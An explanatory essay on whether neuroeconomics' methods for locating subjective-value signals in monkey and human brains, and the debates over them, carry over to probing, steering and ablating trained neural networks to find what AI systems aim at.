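# Differences between locating value in brains and in trained neural networks

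## How value is sought in the brain, and the case for doing the same in networks

Neuroeconomics uses the methods of economics, psychology and neuroscience to study how people and animals make choices. Since it became a field around 2000, much of its work has gone into asking whether the brain contains a signal for how much each option is worth to the one choosing. Evidence from monkeys and people suggests that it does. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind current AI systems, have a problem that seems rather similar, since they want to know what a given system is aiming at and can look inside it. Whether the neuroeconomists' method would carry over to networks depends a good deal on how that method works.

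### Inferring value from choices

The neuroscience paper *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* traces the idea behind the method to Daniel Bernoulli, Adam Smith and Jeremy Bentham, who proposed in the eighteenth century that people choose by computing how much each option is worth to them and comparing the results. According to Washington University School of Medicine, nearly three centuries passed before anyone found concrete evidence of such a computation in a brain.

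Economists managed well enough without that evidence. They worked with revealed preferences, which are inferred from what a chooser picks rather than what it says. If the choices are orderly enough, an economist can summarize them with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) gives the usual conditions. The preferences must be complete (the chooser can rank any two options), transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and independent of context. No utility function fits the choices of someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

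A utility function in this sense summarises behaviour and leaves open whether anything inside the chooser computes the numbers. A bundle of habits, or a long list of rules for particular cases, could in principle produce the same choices, and the same function would describe them. This supports the claim in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex* that behavioural measures alone cannot verify the eighteenth-century proposal. Researchers also had to look in the brain and be able to recognise the quantity if they found it.

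In an early study, Platt and Glimcher (1999) recorded from the lateral intraparietal area of monkeys, which neuroscientists think helps turn visual signals into commands for eye movements. Activity there varied with the size of the reward a monkey could expect from an eye movement and the probability that the movement would be rewarded. When the monkeys could choose between two movements, both their choices and the neural activity followed the relative gain they could expect from each. Platt and Glimcher suggested decision theory as a new framework for studying the brain.

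Reward size and probability, though, are things the experimenter sets. How much a reward is worth to this particular monkey is something only the monkey's choices can reveal. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* dates the "turning point" to experiments in which subjects chose between different goods and the researchers inferred relative values from those choices, then used the inferred values to interpret neural activity. The procedure has four steps:

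1. Offer the chooser many choices between options that differ in at least two respects, such as the kind of juice and the amount of it.
2. Work out from the choices the subjective value of each option, which is how much it is worth to this chooser.
3. Record brain activity during the choices and look for activity that tracks subjective value better than it tracks anything else.
4. Change that activity and see whether the choices change.

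It matters that the options in the first step differ in two respects. If a monkey only chooses between more and less apple juice, it will take more, and a neuron that fires more for the larger amount could be tracking value, volume, or strength of taste. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, argue that any working measure of value therefore needs a trade-off, in which the chooser gives up some of one thing to get some of another.

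Trade-offs also require what neuroeconomists call a common currency, a single internal scale for comparing unlike options. Montague and Berns, in *Neural Economics and the Biological Substrates of Valuation*, observe that many of the things a creature must choose between are "fundamentally unmixable". They argue that a creature choosing between food and safety, which have no natural unit in common, must convert both to a shared scale.

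### A worked example

A monkey's choices between two juices are not perfectly consistent, so the experimenter offers the juices in many different ratios and finds the one at which the monkey is indifferent, taking each about half the time. If that ratio is one drop of juice A to two drops of juice B, a drop of A is worth two drops of B to this monkey. Assuming also that value rises in proportion to the amount, the experimenter can now express the value of every offer in drops of B.

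| Offer | Monkey takes | Drops it gets | Value of the A on offer | Value of the B on offer | Value of what it chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of A or 1 of B | A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 of A or 2 of B | either | 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 of A or 3 of B | B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 of A or 3 of B | A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The table yields predictions about neurons. On the one-to-two offer, a neuron that codes the value of the chosen juice should respond the same way whether the monkey takes one drop of A or two drops of B. A neuron that codes volume should respond more to the two drops. Volume and value change in opposite directions between the last two rows, because the monkey gets fewer drops in the bottom row but values them more. A neuron that codes only which juice the monkey took would respond the same way to one drop of A as to two.

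The numbers in the value columns come only from the monkey's behaviour. No brain data went into them, so a match with a neuron's firing was not guaranteed and is a real finding.

### The founding recordings

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published an experiment of this kind in 2006. Monkeys chose between different juices in varying amounts while the researchers recorded single neurons, mainly in the central part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe three kinds of cell found in the recordings. "Offer value" cells encoded the value of only one of the two juices on offer. "Chosen value" cells encoded the value of whichever juice the monkey chose. "Taste" cells encoded which juice it chose, as a binary signal.

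Padoa-Schioppa and Assad had considered many other variables, including the total value of the two offers and the difference between their values. The three they settled on explained the population's activity significantly better. The comparison covered only the variables on their list, so it could not have identified one they hadn't thought of. But the list was long, and the three variables make sense together. According to a page on the work from Washington University in St. Louis, they cover both the input to a decision (the value of each offer) and its output (which juice the monkey chose and what that juice was worth).

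The experimenters also varied the positions of the juices, so apple juice might appear to the left of the monkey's point of gaze on one trial and to the right on the next, requiring a different eye movement to get it. An offer value cell for apple juice fired the same way in both cases. Its firing depended on the value of the juice regardless of position or movement, unlike that of the cells Platt and Glimcher had recorded, which depended on the gain from a particular eye movement.

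In another study, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad varied the alternative. A cell that encoded the value of apple juice did so in the same way whether the monkey could have had grape juice or water instead. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai call this menu invariance and connect it to the economists' conditions. If each good keeps its value whatever the alternative, choices based on those values must be transitive, so a chooser who takes A over B and B over C will not take C over A. Menu invariance in neurons would therefore explain the transitivity of choices, which economists had simply assumed.

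Later experiments tested other trade-offs. Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex responded to the amount of juice, the delay before it arrived, and the probability and effort of getting it. In one experiment, male macaques gave up some juice for the chance to look at pictures of females, and neurons in the region encoded value as defined by that exchange rate. Juice and pictures are so different that this result makes a common currency much more plausible than a comparison of apple and grape juice does.

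### The evidence from human brain scans

Researchers can seldom put electrodes in people's brains, so most human work uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. A single fMRI study is usually small and can easily mislead. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) pooled 3,933 reported peaks of activity from 206 fMRI studies, which had 3,857 participants in total and a median of 17 each.

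For every point in the brain, the meta-analysis computed the percentage of studies that had reported a peak within 10 millimetres, then tested whether the peaks clustered more densely than chance would explain. It excluded analyses that had examined only a region picked in advance, since those would have biased the results towards regions researchers already believed were involved. It also required evidence of participants' preferences that didn't come from the brain scan, such as choices, ratings, or the safe assumption that people prefer more money to less. One finding about attractive faces did not meet this requirement, because the original researchers had inferred how rewarding a face was from the brain response itself.

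Activity mostly rose with subjective value in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the lower middle of the forehead, and in the front part of the ventral striatum, deep in the brain. This happened both when people were deciding and when they received the outcome, and for money as well as for primary rewards such as food. Bartra and colleagues interpreted these two regions as a general valuation system.

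Other regions, including the anterior insula, gave both positive and negative results. Bartra and colleagues suspect a U-shaped response there, high for both very good and very bad outcomes, which would indicate arousal or salience. Such a signal and a value signal would both increase with larger gains, so researchers need experiments that include losses to tell them apart.

The pooled results show where effects appear, not how large they are. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, later analyzed only studies that had measured value with a type of auction designed to get people to bid what an item is really worth to them. According to a conference abstract of the paper, there were 24 such studies with 731 participants. Willingness to pay was associated with activity in the ventral striatum on both sides of the brain, as in the larger analysis, and in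 several other regions, including parts of the right frontal cortex.

All this belongs to the third step of the procedure. For the fourth step, researchers at Washington University School of Medicine have changed monkeys' choices by changing the activity of such neurons. However, when Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) silenced part of the same region in rats, the rats went on choosing as before (*Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*).

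### Three meanings of "value"

So far, "value" has meant the worth of an option to a particular chooser. People who work on AI also use the word in two other senses, and the three are easy to confuse.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, value means expected future reward. Reward is the signal that the learning process uses to make some behaviour more likely. The value function gives the expected sum of future rewards from a given state:

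V(s) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … | the agent starts in state s]

Each r is the reward at a later step, and E is the average over everything that might happen. Many systems give later rewards less weight. In a maze with a prize at the exit, a square near the exit has a high value even though the agent gets nothing for standing on it. A related quantity, the reward prediction error, is the reward received or newly expected minus the reward expected before. An agent that expected 3 and got 5 has an error of +2, and learns from it.

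Both quantities seem to have counterparts in the brain. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* summarises the usual view that the orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex encode the subjective value of options, while midbrain dopamine neurons and the ventral striatum show activity consistent with reward prediction errors. The two can also diverge in behaviour. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food and has just eaten its fill. More food is worth little to it now, but a habit built up over many earlier trials can still carry a high estimate of the reward for pressing, so the rat may well press.

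In everyday use, "values" means moral and personal ones such as fairness or loyalty. Most people mean these when they ask whether an AI system shares human values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that much of people's intuitive feeling for fairness, safety and beauty rests on biological instincts so old that nobody can fully explain where the feeling comes from. It also describes a goal as an outcome that seems reachable and scores high on a person's value system. If that is right, moral values and the worth of options are connected in humans. They still have to be measured separately, since a monkey's exchange rate between two juices doesn't show what, if anything, the monkey thinks is fair.

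### The same steps in a network

An artificial neural network does simple arithmetic in a series of layers. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, and they are roughly analogous to firing rates in a brain. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are otherwise fixed, until its outputs improve by some chosen measure. In a reinforcement learning agent, the part that selects actions is called the policy, or actor.

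Training a language model takes two stages. In pretraining, the network learns only to predict text, which produces a pretrained, or base, model. Post-training then gives the model its assistant behaviour and further skills. Both kinds of model can write in the voice of many characters, or personas, and the default assistant is one of them.

Researchers have three main tools for relating a network's activations to its behaviour. A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity from the activations. Steering means adding a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the activations to see how behaviour changes. Ablation means removing or zeroing part of the network to see what depends on it. Probing corresponds to the third step of the neuroeconomic procedure. Steering and ablation correspond to the fourth, since steering is analogous to stimulating neurons and ablation to a lesion.

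Neuroscientists already have something very like a probe. *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications* (2025) describes a decoder that estimates monkeys' subjective values and upcoming choices from recordings of their orbitofrontal neurons during a simple choice task. The long-term aim is a brain-machine interface that acts on what its user wants.

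At least one paper on language models follows the neuroeconomic sequence almost step for step. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gives a model two tasks at a time and has it choose which to carry out. It fits a utility score for each task from many such choices, picking the scores that make the observed choices most likely. It then trains a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations, and steers the model along the probe's direction.

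The paper sets three tests for an "evaluative representation", an internal state that encodes how favourable something is to the system and helps drive the system's choices. A direction in the model's activations must predict what the model prefers across tasks and contexts, its response to a task must change when the model's evaluation of that task changes, and steering along it must change what the model chooses. Most of this resembles Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's approach to finding value in the brain.

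### The argument by analogy

The case for treating networks as neuroeconomists treat brains has mostly been made in pieces, but it is roughly that the search for value in the brain succeeded because researchers knew from theory what they were looking for. Choice theory gave them a quantity, a way to measure it from behaviour alone, and predictions about which changes a value signal should ignore (left or right, grape or water) and which it should follow. A large network, like a brain, has an enormous number of internal states, many of which will correlate with something it does. Without a prior account of what a goal is and how it shows up in behaviour, a researcher has no principled way to pick out the states that matter. So a search for an AI system's goals also needs a theory, and choice theory is an obvious candidate.

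A second study of language models illustrates the point about correlation. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) examines pairs of words with a customary order, such as "salt and pepper". It trains probes on a model's activations to predict how strongly ordinary text favours one order over the other, averages the results into a steering vector, and tests whether adding that vector changes the order the model prefers. The study of task choices uses nearly the same tools, and both papers use the word "preferences", but nobody would say that a model has "salt and pepper" as a goal. The two cases differ in which quantity the researchers chose to look for and why they thought it was related to the system's goals, neither of which a probe can provide.

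Some people have looked for goals more directly. *Trying to isolate objectives*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to find the high-level structure in a network that corresponds to a reinforcement learning model's objective, instead of building up an understanding from small components. The post presents its ideas as flawed and explains the mistakes. Any attempt of this sort raises the question of what a structure would have to do to count as the objective, which choice theory answered for the neuroeconomists.

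The history supports the claim that theory helped the search for value in the brain. Platt and Glimcher borrowed their framework from decision theory, and the 2006 experiment would make no sense without the notion of subjective value. But the theory had been around since the eighteenth century, and for most of that time nobody could record from a neuron in a monkey as it chose, so better instruments must also have contributed. A theory can also be useful in this way without being quite true. Bartra and colleagues acknowledge well-studied anomalies in the idea that people maximise value, but still call it enormously productive. Finally, one success in one kind of system is weak support for a general rule about how such searches must proceed.

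Brains and networks also differ in four ways that affect the analogy. Researchers with full access to a network can record and alter every activation, whereas neuroscientists can reach only a small part of a brain at a time. Some reinforcement learning agents have an output that their designers trained to estimate expected future reward and labelled "value" from the start. Language models lack the evolved reward circuits that animals have. And a pretrained model may have no single utility function, because it has learned to continue text by many people with different aims.

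## Whether the brain has a value signal to find

The argument by analogy rests on the premise that neuroeconomists found value in the brain, and most people in the field would agree that they did. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, report that current models of decision-making consistently treat computing value as a prerequisite for choice. A minority thinks the recordings show something less, and Hayden and Niv (2021) collect the main objections in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. Hayden also co-authored some of the monkey studies that other researchers cite as evidence for a common currency.

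Hayden and Niv use "value" to mean a single number for an item's worth, on a scale that covers every kind of good and on which distances are meaningful, so that an option can be worth 4 and not merely more than its rival. In reinforcement learning terms, this is the reward from one event, not the value function. They accept that the brain can compute such numbers when it has to, but doubt that it usually does. Someone choosing between an orange and a car doesn't need to assign a number to either, because they can pick the orange if they are thirsty or the car if they have somewhere to go.

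### What else the neurons could be tracking

Researchers infer value from choices, so anything else that influences choices will correlate with the inferred value. A better reward holds an animal's attention, arouses it and makes it move more vigorously. These changes all affect activity in the regions that neuroeconomists associate with value.

Another possibility is that the neurons encode the identity of the reward. Suppose an experiment uses three rewards, and each neuron has an arbitrary firing rate for each of them. The three rates can fall in six orders, so by chance the rates of about a sixth of the neurons would match the monkey's ranking of the rewards, and those of another sixth would match the reverse. Hayden and Niv point out that real recordings look rather like this, with some orbitofrontal neurons firing more as value rises, others firing less, and most showing no relationship.

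The more options there are, the less likely a neuron's responses are to match the monkey's order of preference by chance. With five options, only one neuron in 120 would match by chance, and the juice experiments used many different amounts. Satiety offers a cleaner test because it changes what a juice is worth to the monkey without changing which juice it is. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, found that monkeys lost interest in some juices faster than others as they drank, and that their choices and the responses of their orbitofrontal neurons shifted accordingly.

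Attention is harder to rule out. Dang, Antono and colleagues (2024), in *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, scanned people as they chose between tones and coloured patterns whose chances of reward kept changing. The orbitofrontal cortex carried separate value signals for sights and sounds, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex carried a value signal common to both. In a control task, the same people chose among the same tones and patterns, but a cue told them whether to switch. The orbitofrontal signals were absent in this task, so they can't have come from seeing and hearing alone, but a rewarded tone may still attract more attention than an unrewarded one.

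### Value relative to the alternative

A value signal of the kind Hayden and Niv have in mind should stay the same whatever else is on offer, but the signal changed with the options in Tremblay and Schultz's 1999 study, the first to report value-coding neurons in this region. Wolfram Schultz's *OFC reward preference*, a short web page on the study, describes one neuron. When the options were cereal and apple, the monkey preferred apple and the neuron responded more to apple. When the options were apple and raisin, the monkey preferred raisin and the neuron responded to raisin but no longer to apple.

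Hayden and Niv think the simplest explanation is that such a neuron encodes a preference between the two options. If so, its activity reflects a comparison that has already happened, and the inputs to that comparison must have come from somewhere else. A researcher recording from the neuron could learn that the monkey prefers apple to cereal, which its choices had already shown, but not how much it values an apple.

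The other explanation is that the neuron does encode value but adjusts its scale. A neuron can fire only so fast, so reserving most of its range for rewards that aren't currently available would be wasteful. Suppose a neuron's firing rises from 0 to 20 spikes per second as offers go from 0 to 5 drops, and the experimenter then raises the maximum to 10 drops. If the neuron spreads the same firing range over the new offers, 8 spikes per second now means 4 drops instead of 2. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that offer value cells adapt in roughly this way. Without correction, this adaptation would bias choices. Changing the range did not change the monkeys' preferences, so the paper concludes that the decision circuit must correct for the adaptation. If this explanation is right, the neuron still carries information about value, but a researcher needs to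 know the range of offers to decode it.

The brain probably has signals both for an option's own value and for its value relative to other options. In *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex*, 28% of neurons in the medial orbitofrontal cortex encoded the value of an option relative to its alternative. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, people with epilepsy bid on snacks while electrodes in their brains recorded activity. Activity at some orbitofrontal sites rose with the value of the snack, while activity at other sites also reflected the value of snacks offered earlier.

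### No measure of value apart from choice

Researchers have no measure of value other than choice, so even if they found neurons whose firing matched a monkey's preferences perfectly, they couldn't show that the neurons encode value and not just preference. To show this, they would need a case in which the two differ. Directing people's attention to an item seems to produce one, because people then choose the item more often although nothing about it has improved. But without a separate measure of value, the experimenter can't say that the item's value stayed the same. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem", after Einstein, because there is no outside frame of reference to measure against. They add that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex does change when such methods change people's preferences.

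An economist who defines subjective value as whatever choices reveal can reply that the item's value went up and the neurons' activity changed with it. That is consistent, but if every change in choice counts as a change in value, value can't explain why the choice changed.

In *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020) found that value and choice correspond to separable patterns of activity across a population of monkey neurons, so the value signal reflects more than the monkey's upcoming choice. The harder task of separating value from the monkey's standing preferences still has to be done.

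### The additivity test

Hayden and Niv describe a result that would make their position harder to defend. A monkey learns that each of two pictures predicts 0.1 ml of juice and that a third predicts 0.2 ml. It then sees the first two pictures together for the first time. If a group of neurons encodes value, its response to the pair should resemble its response to the third picture. If it encodes the identity of each picture, there is no reason to expect this resemblance. Both offers total 0.2 ml, so the test works even if a second helping is worth less to the monkey than the first. Ideally, the response would also stay the same when mere exposure to a picture made the monkey choose it more often. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run the test.

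Neurons that encode the volume of juice rather than its value would also pass this test, and ruling them out requires using goods of different kinds.

An experiment from two years earlier comes close, and it does use different goods. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, offered monkeys bundles of two juices and varied the amount of each. One monkey was indifferent between 0.8 ml of blackcurrant and a mixture of 0.3 ml of blackcurrant with 0.3 ml of grape. These two bundles lie on the same indifference curve, which is a line through all the bundles a monkey likes equally on a graph with one juice on each axis. A value neuron should respond equally to every bundle on one curve and differently to bundles on a higher or lower one. A neuron that encodes volume should respond differently to the two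 bundles in the example, because they contain 0.8 ml and 0.6 ml.

Of 325 neurons that were active in the task, 139 changed their response between the curves but not along them, as value neurons should. Another 68 failed because their response also changed along the curves. More than 90% of 585 responses to 396 bundles that had not been used to fit the neural curves fell within the expected range.

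This is good evidence that some neurons combine two unlike goods into one signal, but it falls short of the additivity test. The bundles were new to the fitted curves but not necessarily to the monkeys, and indifference curves rank bundles without showing how much better one is than another. The count of 139 is also hard to interpret because it comes from trials in which the alternative was an empty bundle. Zheng and colleagues note that when the alternative is worth zero, an option's value equals its advantage over the alternative, so these trials can't be used to distinguish absolute coding from relative coding. When both bundles contained juice, Pastor-Bernier and colleagues found 152 neurons that followed the curves. Of these, 51 encoded the value of the chosen bundle whatever the alternative was, and 18 encoded its advantage over the other bundle.

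People's brains seem to rescale more than that. Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, asked 14 people to bid on snacks, household goods and pairs of these, then scanned each of them on three days. Pairs were worth less than their two items added together. By the fitted line, someone who would pay $3 for each of two items would pay about $5.20 for both. A decoder trained on brain activity for single items could predict the value of pairs in several prefrontal regions. In some of those regions, a decoder trained on pairs could also predict the value of single items, which suggests a shared code. But activity rose less steeply with value for pairs than for single items, even though the two kinds of trial came in random order. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an item's value relative to others of its type explained activity better than its dollar value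 did. Cross and colleagues conclude that their results do not support a common currency that stays fixed across contexts.

The newest monkey evidence comes from the amygdala, a region deep in the temporal lobe. In *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026) tested an axiom of expected utility theory under which a chooser who ranks three gambles should find some mixture of the best and the worst exactly as good as the middle one. Two macaques chose as the axiom requires. Their amygdala neurons responded to the probability and size of rewards in a way that matched each monkey's preferences, with equal responses to options between which the monkey was indifferent. The neurons did so even in a task without choices, which counts against the view that these signals are only the results of comparisons.

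### Choosing well without values

Hayden and Niv also need to show that an animal could choose sensibly without a value signal. One of their examples is a swarm of bees choosing a new home. Sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, such as size and exposure to wind. Each scout checks only three or four of these, not very accurately, and signals to other bees if the site seems good enough. Support for a site attracts more support until one site wins. The strength of a scout's signal correlates weakly with the site's overall value, but no bee has worked out that value.

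Their main example is the actor in a reinforcement learning agent, choosing among four actions that pay 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A critic keeps a running estimate of how much juice to expect. If the actor begins by trying all four equally often, that estimate settles near the average, 2.25 drops, and the four actions produce these reward prediction errors:

| Action | Drops | Error when the critic expects 2.25 | Possible final weight |
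|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −1.25 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Third | 3 | +0.75 | 1 |
| Fourth | 3 | +0.75 | 0 |

A positive error makes the actor more likely to repeat the action, and a negative error makes it less likely. As the poorer actions drop out, the critic's estimate rises towards 3. The third and fourth actions are equally good, but if the actor happens to take the third more often early on, the third gets more of the increases and the actor takes it even more often. The actor may end up always taking the third action, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0.

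The actor now gets as much juice as possible, but its weights no longer show what the actions are worth. A researcher who read them as values would conclude that the fourth action was as bad as the first, when it yields three times as much juice. Partway through learning, the weights might be 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2, which hardly reflect the actions' values any better. The critic does hold a number that represents juice, but it has only one for the whole situation and none for the separate actions.

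Some evidence suggests that people learn like this. Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015) in which people learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward, and separately which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. Later they tended to choose the better of the punishing options over the worse of the rewarding ones. Learning what each option was worth would not explain this preference, but learning to pick one option in each pair and avoid the other would. However, a value signal that was rescaled for each pair would lead to the same mistake, so the result is clearer evidence against a fixed value scale than against a value signal of any kind.

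### Sripada's three distinctions

In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) replies that critics have attacked too simple a version of the idea, in which the brain calculates the value of every option whenever it chooses. He makes three distinctions.

A common currency may operate at the moment of decision, or only during learning. Sripada thinks that policy-gradient methods, which adjust an actor directly towards more reward, rely on value despite their reputation for doing without it. They raise or lower each weight according to the total reward that followed, and food and safety both count towards that single total. He adds that the finished policy also carries information about value, since it shows which actions maximize value.

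Suppose a planning system values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a habit system simply recommends B. These outputs have no common scale, but the brain could still compare how worthwhile it is to follow each system, given how accurate, fast and effortful each has been. Sripada cites experiments in which people relied more on laborious planning when accuracy earned larger rewards, but only where planning improved accuracy. Similarly, he grants that a person using a rule of thumb does not choose among the options directly on the basis of value, but argues that value helps explain why they picked that rule.

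The last distinction is between a formal currency and a mechanistic one. A formal currency, such as economists' utility, only summarizes preferences, while a mechanistic currency is a quantity inside the chooser that causes them. The preferences it causes need not be consistent. Suppose employers are split between candidate A, who has the better personality, and candidate B, who works harder. Adding a third candidate much like A takes choices mainly from A. In one model that Sripada favours, evidence builds up for each candidate as attention moves between the two qualities. A and the newcomer share the gains when attention is on personality, while B gains alone when it is on work ethic. The model uses a common scale throughout, but no fixed utility function fits the choices.

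### Whether the reply helps someone looking for value

Sripada seems right that learning from reward requires something like a common currency, but his argument does not show that the currency is still there after learning, as it must be if someone is to find it by examining the chooser then. Total reward shaped the juice-drop actor during learning, but the final weights do not preserve it. The same weights would fit payoffs of 0, 0, 3 and 3 drops, or 2.9, 2.9, 3 and 3. Someone could infer from them at most that the third action is among the best, and only if they already knew that the actor had learned successfully and what it was learning to get. The weights do not contain the exchange rates that a neuroeconomist is trying to recover. The prospects are better in a living animal, because it goes on learning and researchers can record the learning signals as they occur.

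His defence of value as a mechanistic currency makes a value mechanism more plausible but also harder to find by the usual method. If the values inferred from choices shift whenever the available options change, there may be no single set of values for a brain signal to match, and a real signal could look like noise.

A better argument for value at the moment of choice is what Sripada calls "How else?". The juice-drop actor faces the same four actions every time, so it can rely on habit. The monkeys in the 2019 experiment chose among mixtures, 618 in all. These form 190,653 possible pairs, and storing a separate preference for each pair would be very clumsy when 618 values would do. The argument isn't conclusive, because a rule such as "take the one with more blackcurrant" also covers new pairs without using values. But that rule could not produce the monkeys' steady trade-offs between the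 juices. The more varied the choices a system handles consistently, the more likely it seems that it has some common scale.

### Goods that may have no common scale

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, doubt that people have a universal scale of value. They think people compare options by whichever value matters at the time, which they call a covering value. For example, a university might be choosing between two researchers, one with an h-index (a measure of how often others cite her work) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10, and the other with an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. The university can say who is better at research and who is better at teaching, but if no covering value includes both, it can't say whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching score.

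Without a common scale, exact amounts are of little use for trading one value against another, and ranks do just as well. But choosing by ranks leads to trouble. Walasek and Brown give the example of three apartments that someone ranks on three counts:

| | Location | Rent | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment 1 | best | worst | middle |
| Apartment 2 | middle | best | worst |
| Apartment 3 | worst | middle | best |

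Apartment 1 beats apartment 2 on two of three criteria, apartment 2 beats apartment 3 on two, and apartment 3 beats apartment 1 on two. Someone who always picks the apartment that wins on most criteria will have circular preferences, so no utility function can describe their choices.

Walasek and Brown reply that the signal in brain recordings may track how well an option serves whichever covering value is relevant, even if there is no higher scale. Experiments that only compare juices can't easily refute this, since blackcurrant and grape both serve thirst. It is harder to explain why monkeys gave up juice to look at pictures. But people are quite bad at putting consistent prices on things like health and pain relief, which would be odd if they had a universal scale. A common currency for some goods and not others would fit both findings.

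The brain may also use more than one measure of value. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, point out that reward value affects activity in many regions, even the primary visual cortex. Studies of rats had mostly failed to find abstract value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex, and in both rats and monkeys value-related activity appeared earlier in the ventral striatum than in the frontal regions. If several systems calculate value differently, they could disagree, and nobody yet knew how the brain would resolve the disagreement.

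### What the analogy may assume

Researchers looking for value in a network can reasonably use choices as a guide to internal signals, since choices in monkeys led to neurons that follow preferences across different goods and amounts. Such a signal may not keep a fixed scale, so anyone who fits a probe in one setting should check it in others before treating its output as a measure of worth. A probe that learns from choices also has the relativity problem, because a good fit can't show that the network has a value behind its preferences.

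The brain result also doesn't guarantee that a capable chooser contains a value signal. If a search of a network finds none, the network may still pursue some outcomes very reliably, as the juice-drop actor does. Sripada treats the common currency as an empirical claim that could hold in one domain and fail in another, and this is probably the right approach for networks too. The search looks most promising where a system makes consistent trade-offs between options it has never encountered before.

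## What complete access to a network makes possible

A researcher who has a network's weights can rerun the network later and get exactly the same numbers, whereas a neuroscientist can record from a monkey's neuron only while the electrode stays in place and the animal is thirsty enough to keep doing the task. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short essay by Chris Olah, lists six such advantages. Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, says he knows little about neuroscience but is struck by how much easier his own job is.

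| | Living brain | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Record | A sample of neurons, or blood oxygen as an indirect sign of activity | Every activation, for millions of inputs |
| Repeat | The animal tires, drinks its fill and learns | The same input gives the same activations |
| Copy | No two brains have the same neurons | Any number of exact copies |
| Alter | A current excites all sorts of cells near the electrode | Any activation or weight, by any amount |
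| Undo | Stimulation wears off, but a lesion is permanent | Reload the original weights |

Neuroscientists have put great effort into mapping how neurons connect. Olah points out that even a complete map would not show how strongly each connection excites or inhibits, whereas a network's file contains all of those strengths. Interventions on a network can also be very precise. He cites Hilton and colleagues (2020), who ablated features in a game-playing agent and blinded it to one particular enemy while leaving its other skills intact.

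Another of his advantages could help with a weakness in the founding recordings. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad could compare only the variables on their own list. In an image network, a researcher can start from random noise and adjust the picture until it activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. Whatever appears in the picture is there because it made the neuron respond more, so a supposed detector of dog heads may turn out to respond only to an eye. The same method might show that a supposed value signal responds to brightness, even if nobody had thought to test for that.

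All this requires access to the network's weights. Most outsiders can only send queries to the strongest language models, so they have to infer what a model values only from its choices, as economists do with people.

### Stimulating a monkey's brain

The best evidence that value signals drive choices comes from electrical stimulation. Researchers can't use an electrode to stimulate only the neurons that code the value of apple juice and see whether a monkey then takes more of it, because the neurons for different juices are mixed together and the current excites them all. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) found two ways around this problem in three rhesus monkeys.

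Ballesta and colleagues offered monkeys two juices, one after the other on a screen, and passed a fairly strong current (at least 100 microamperes) through the orbitofrontal cortex during one of the offers. When the current came during the first offer (29 sessions), the monkeys leaned towards the second. When it came during the second offer (25 other sessions), they leaned towards the first, and their choices also became more erratic. These effects faded at lower currents. The researchers think the strong current disrupted the valuation of whichever juice was on the screen and, during the second offer, the comparison between the two as well.

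Disrupting a region shows that it matters, but not that more activity there means more value. For that, the other experiment relied on the way these neurons rescale, which makes an extra spike stand for more value when the range of offers is wide. Suppose the offers of juice A are worth from 0 to 10 units and those of juice B from 0 to 4, and that both groups of neurons fire at 0 to 20 spikes per second. A weak current that adds 2 spikes per second to every neuron adds a tenth of the range, which is 1 unit for A but only 0.4 for B. The monkey should then lean towards A. In general:

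change in relative value = (added firing ÷ firing range) × (value range of A − value range of B) ÷ value of one drop of B

Relative value here is the number of drops of B that the monkey treats as equal to one drop of A.

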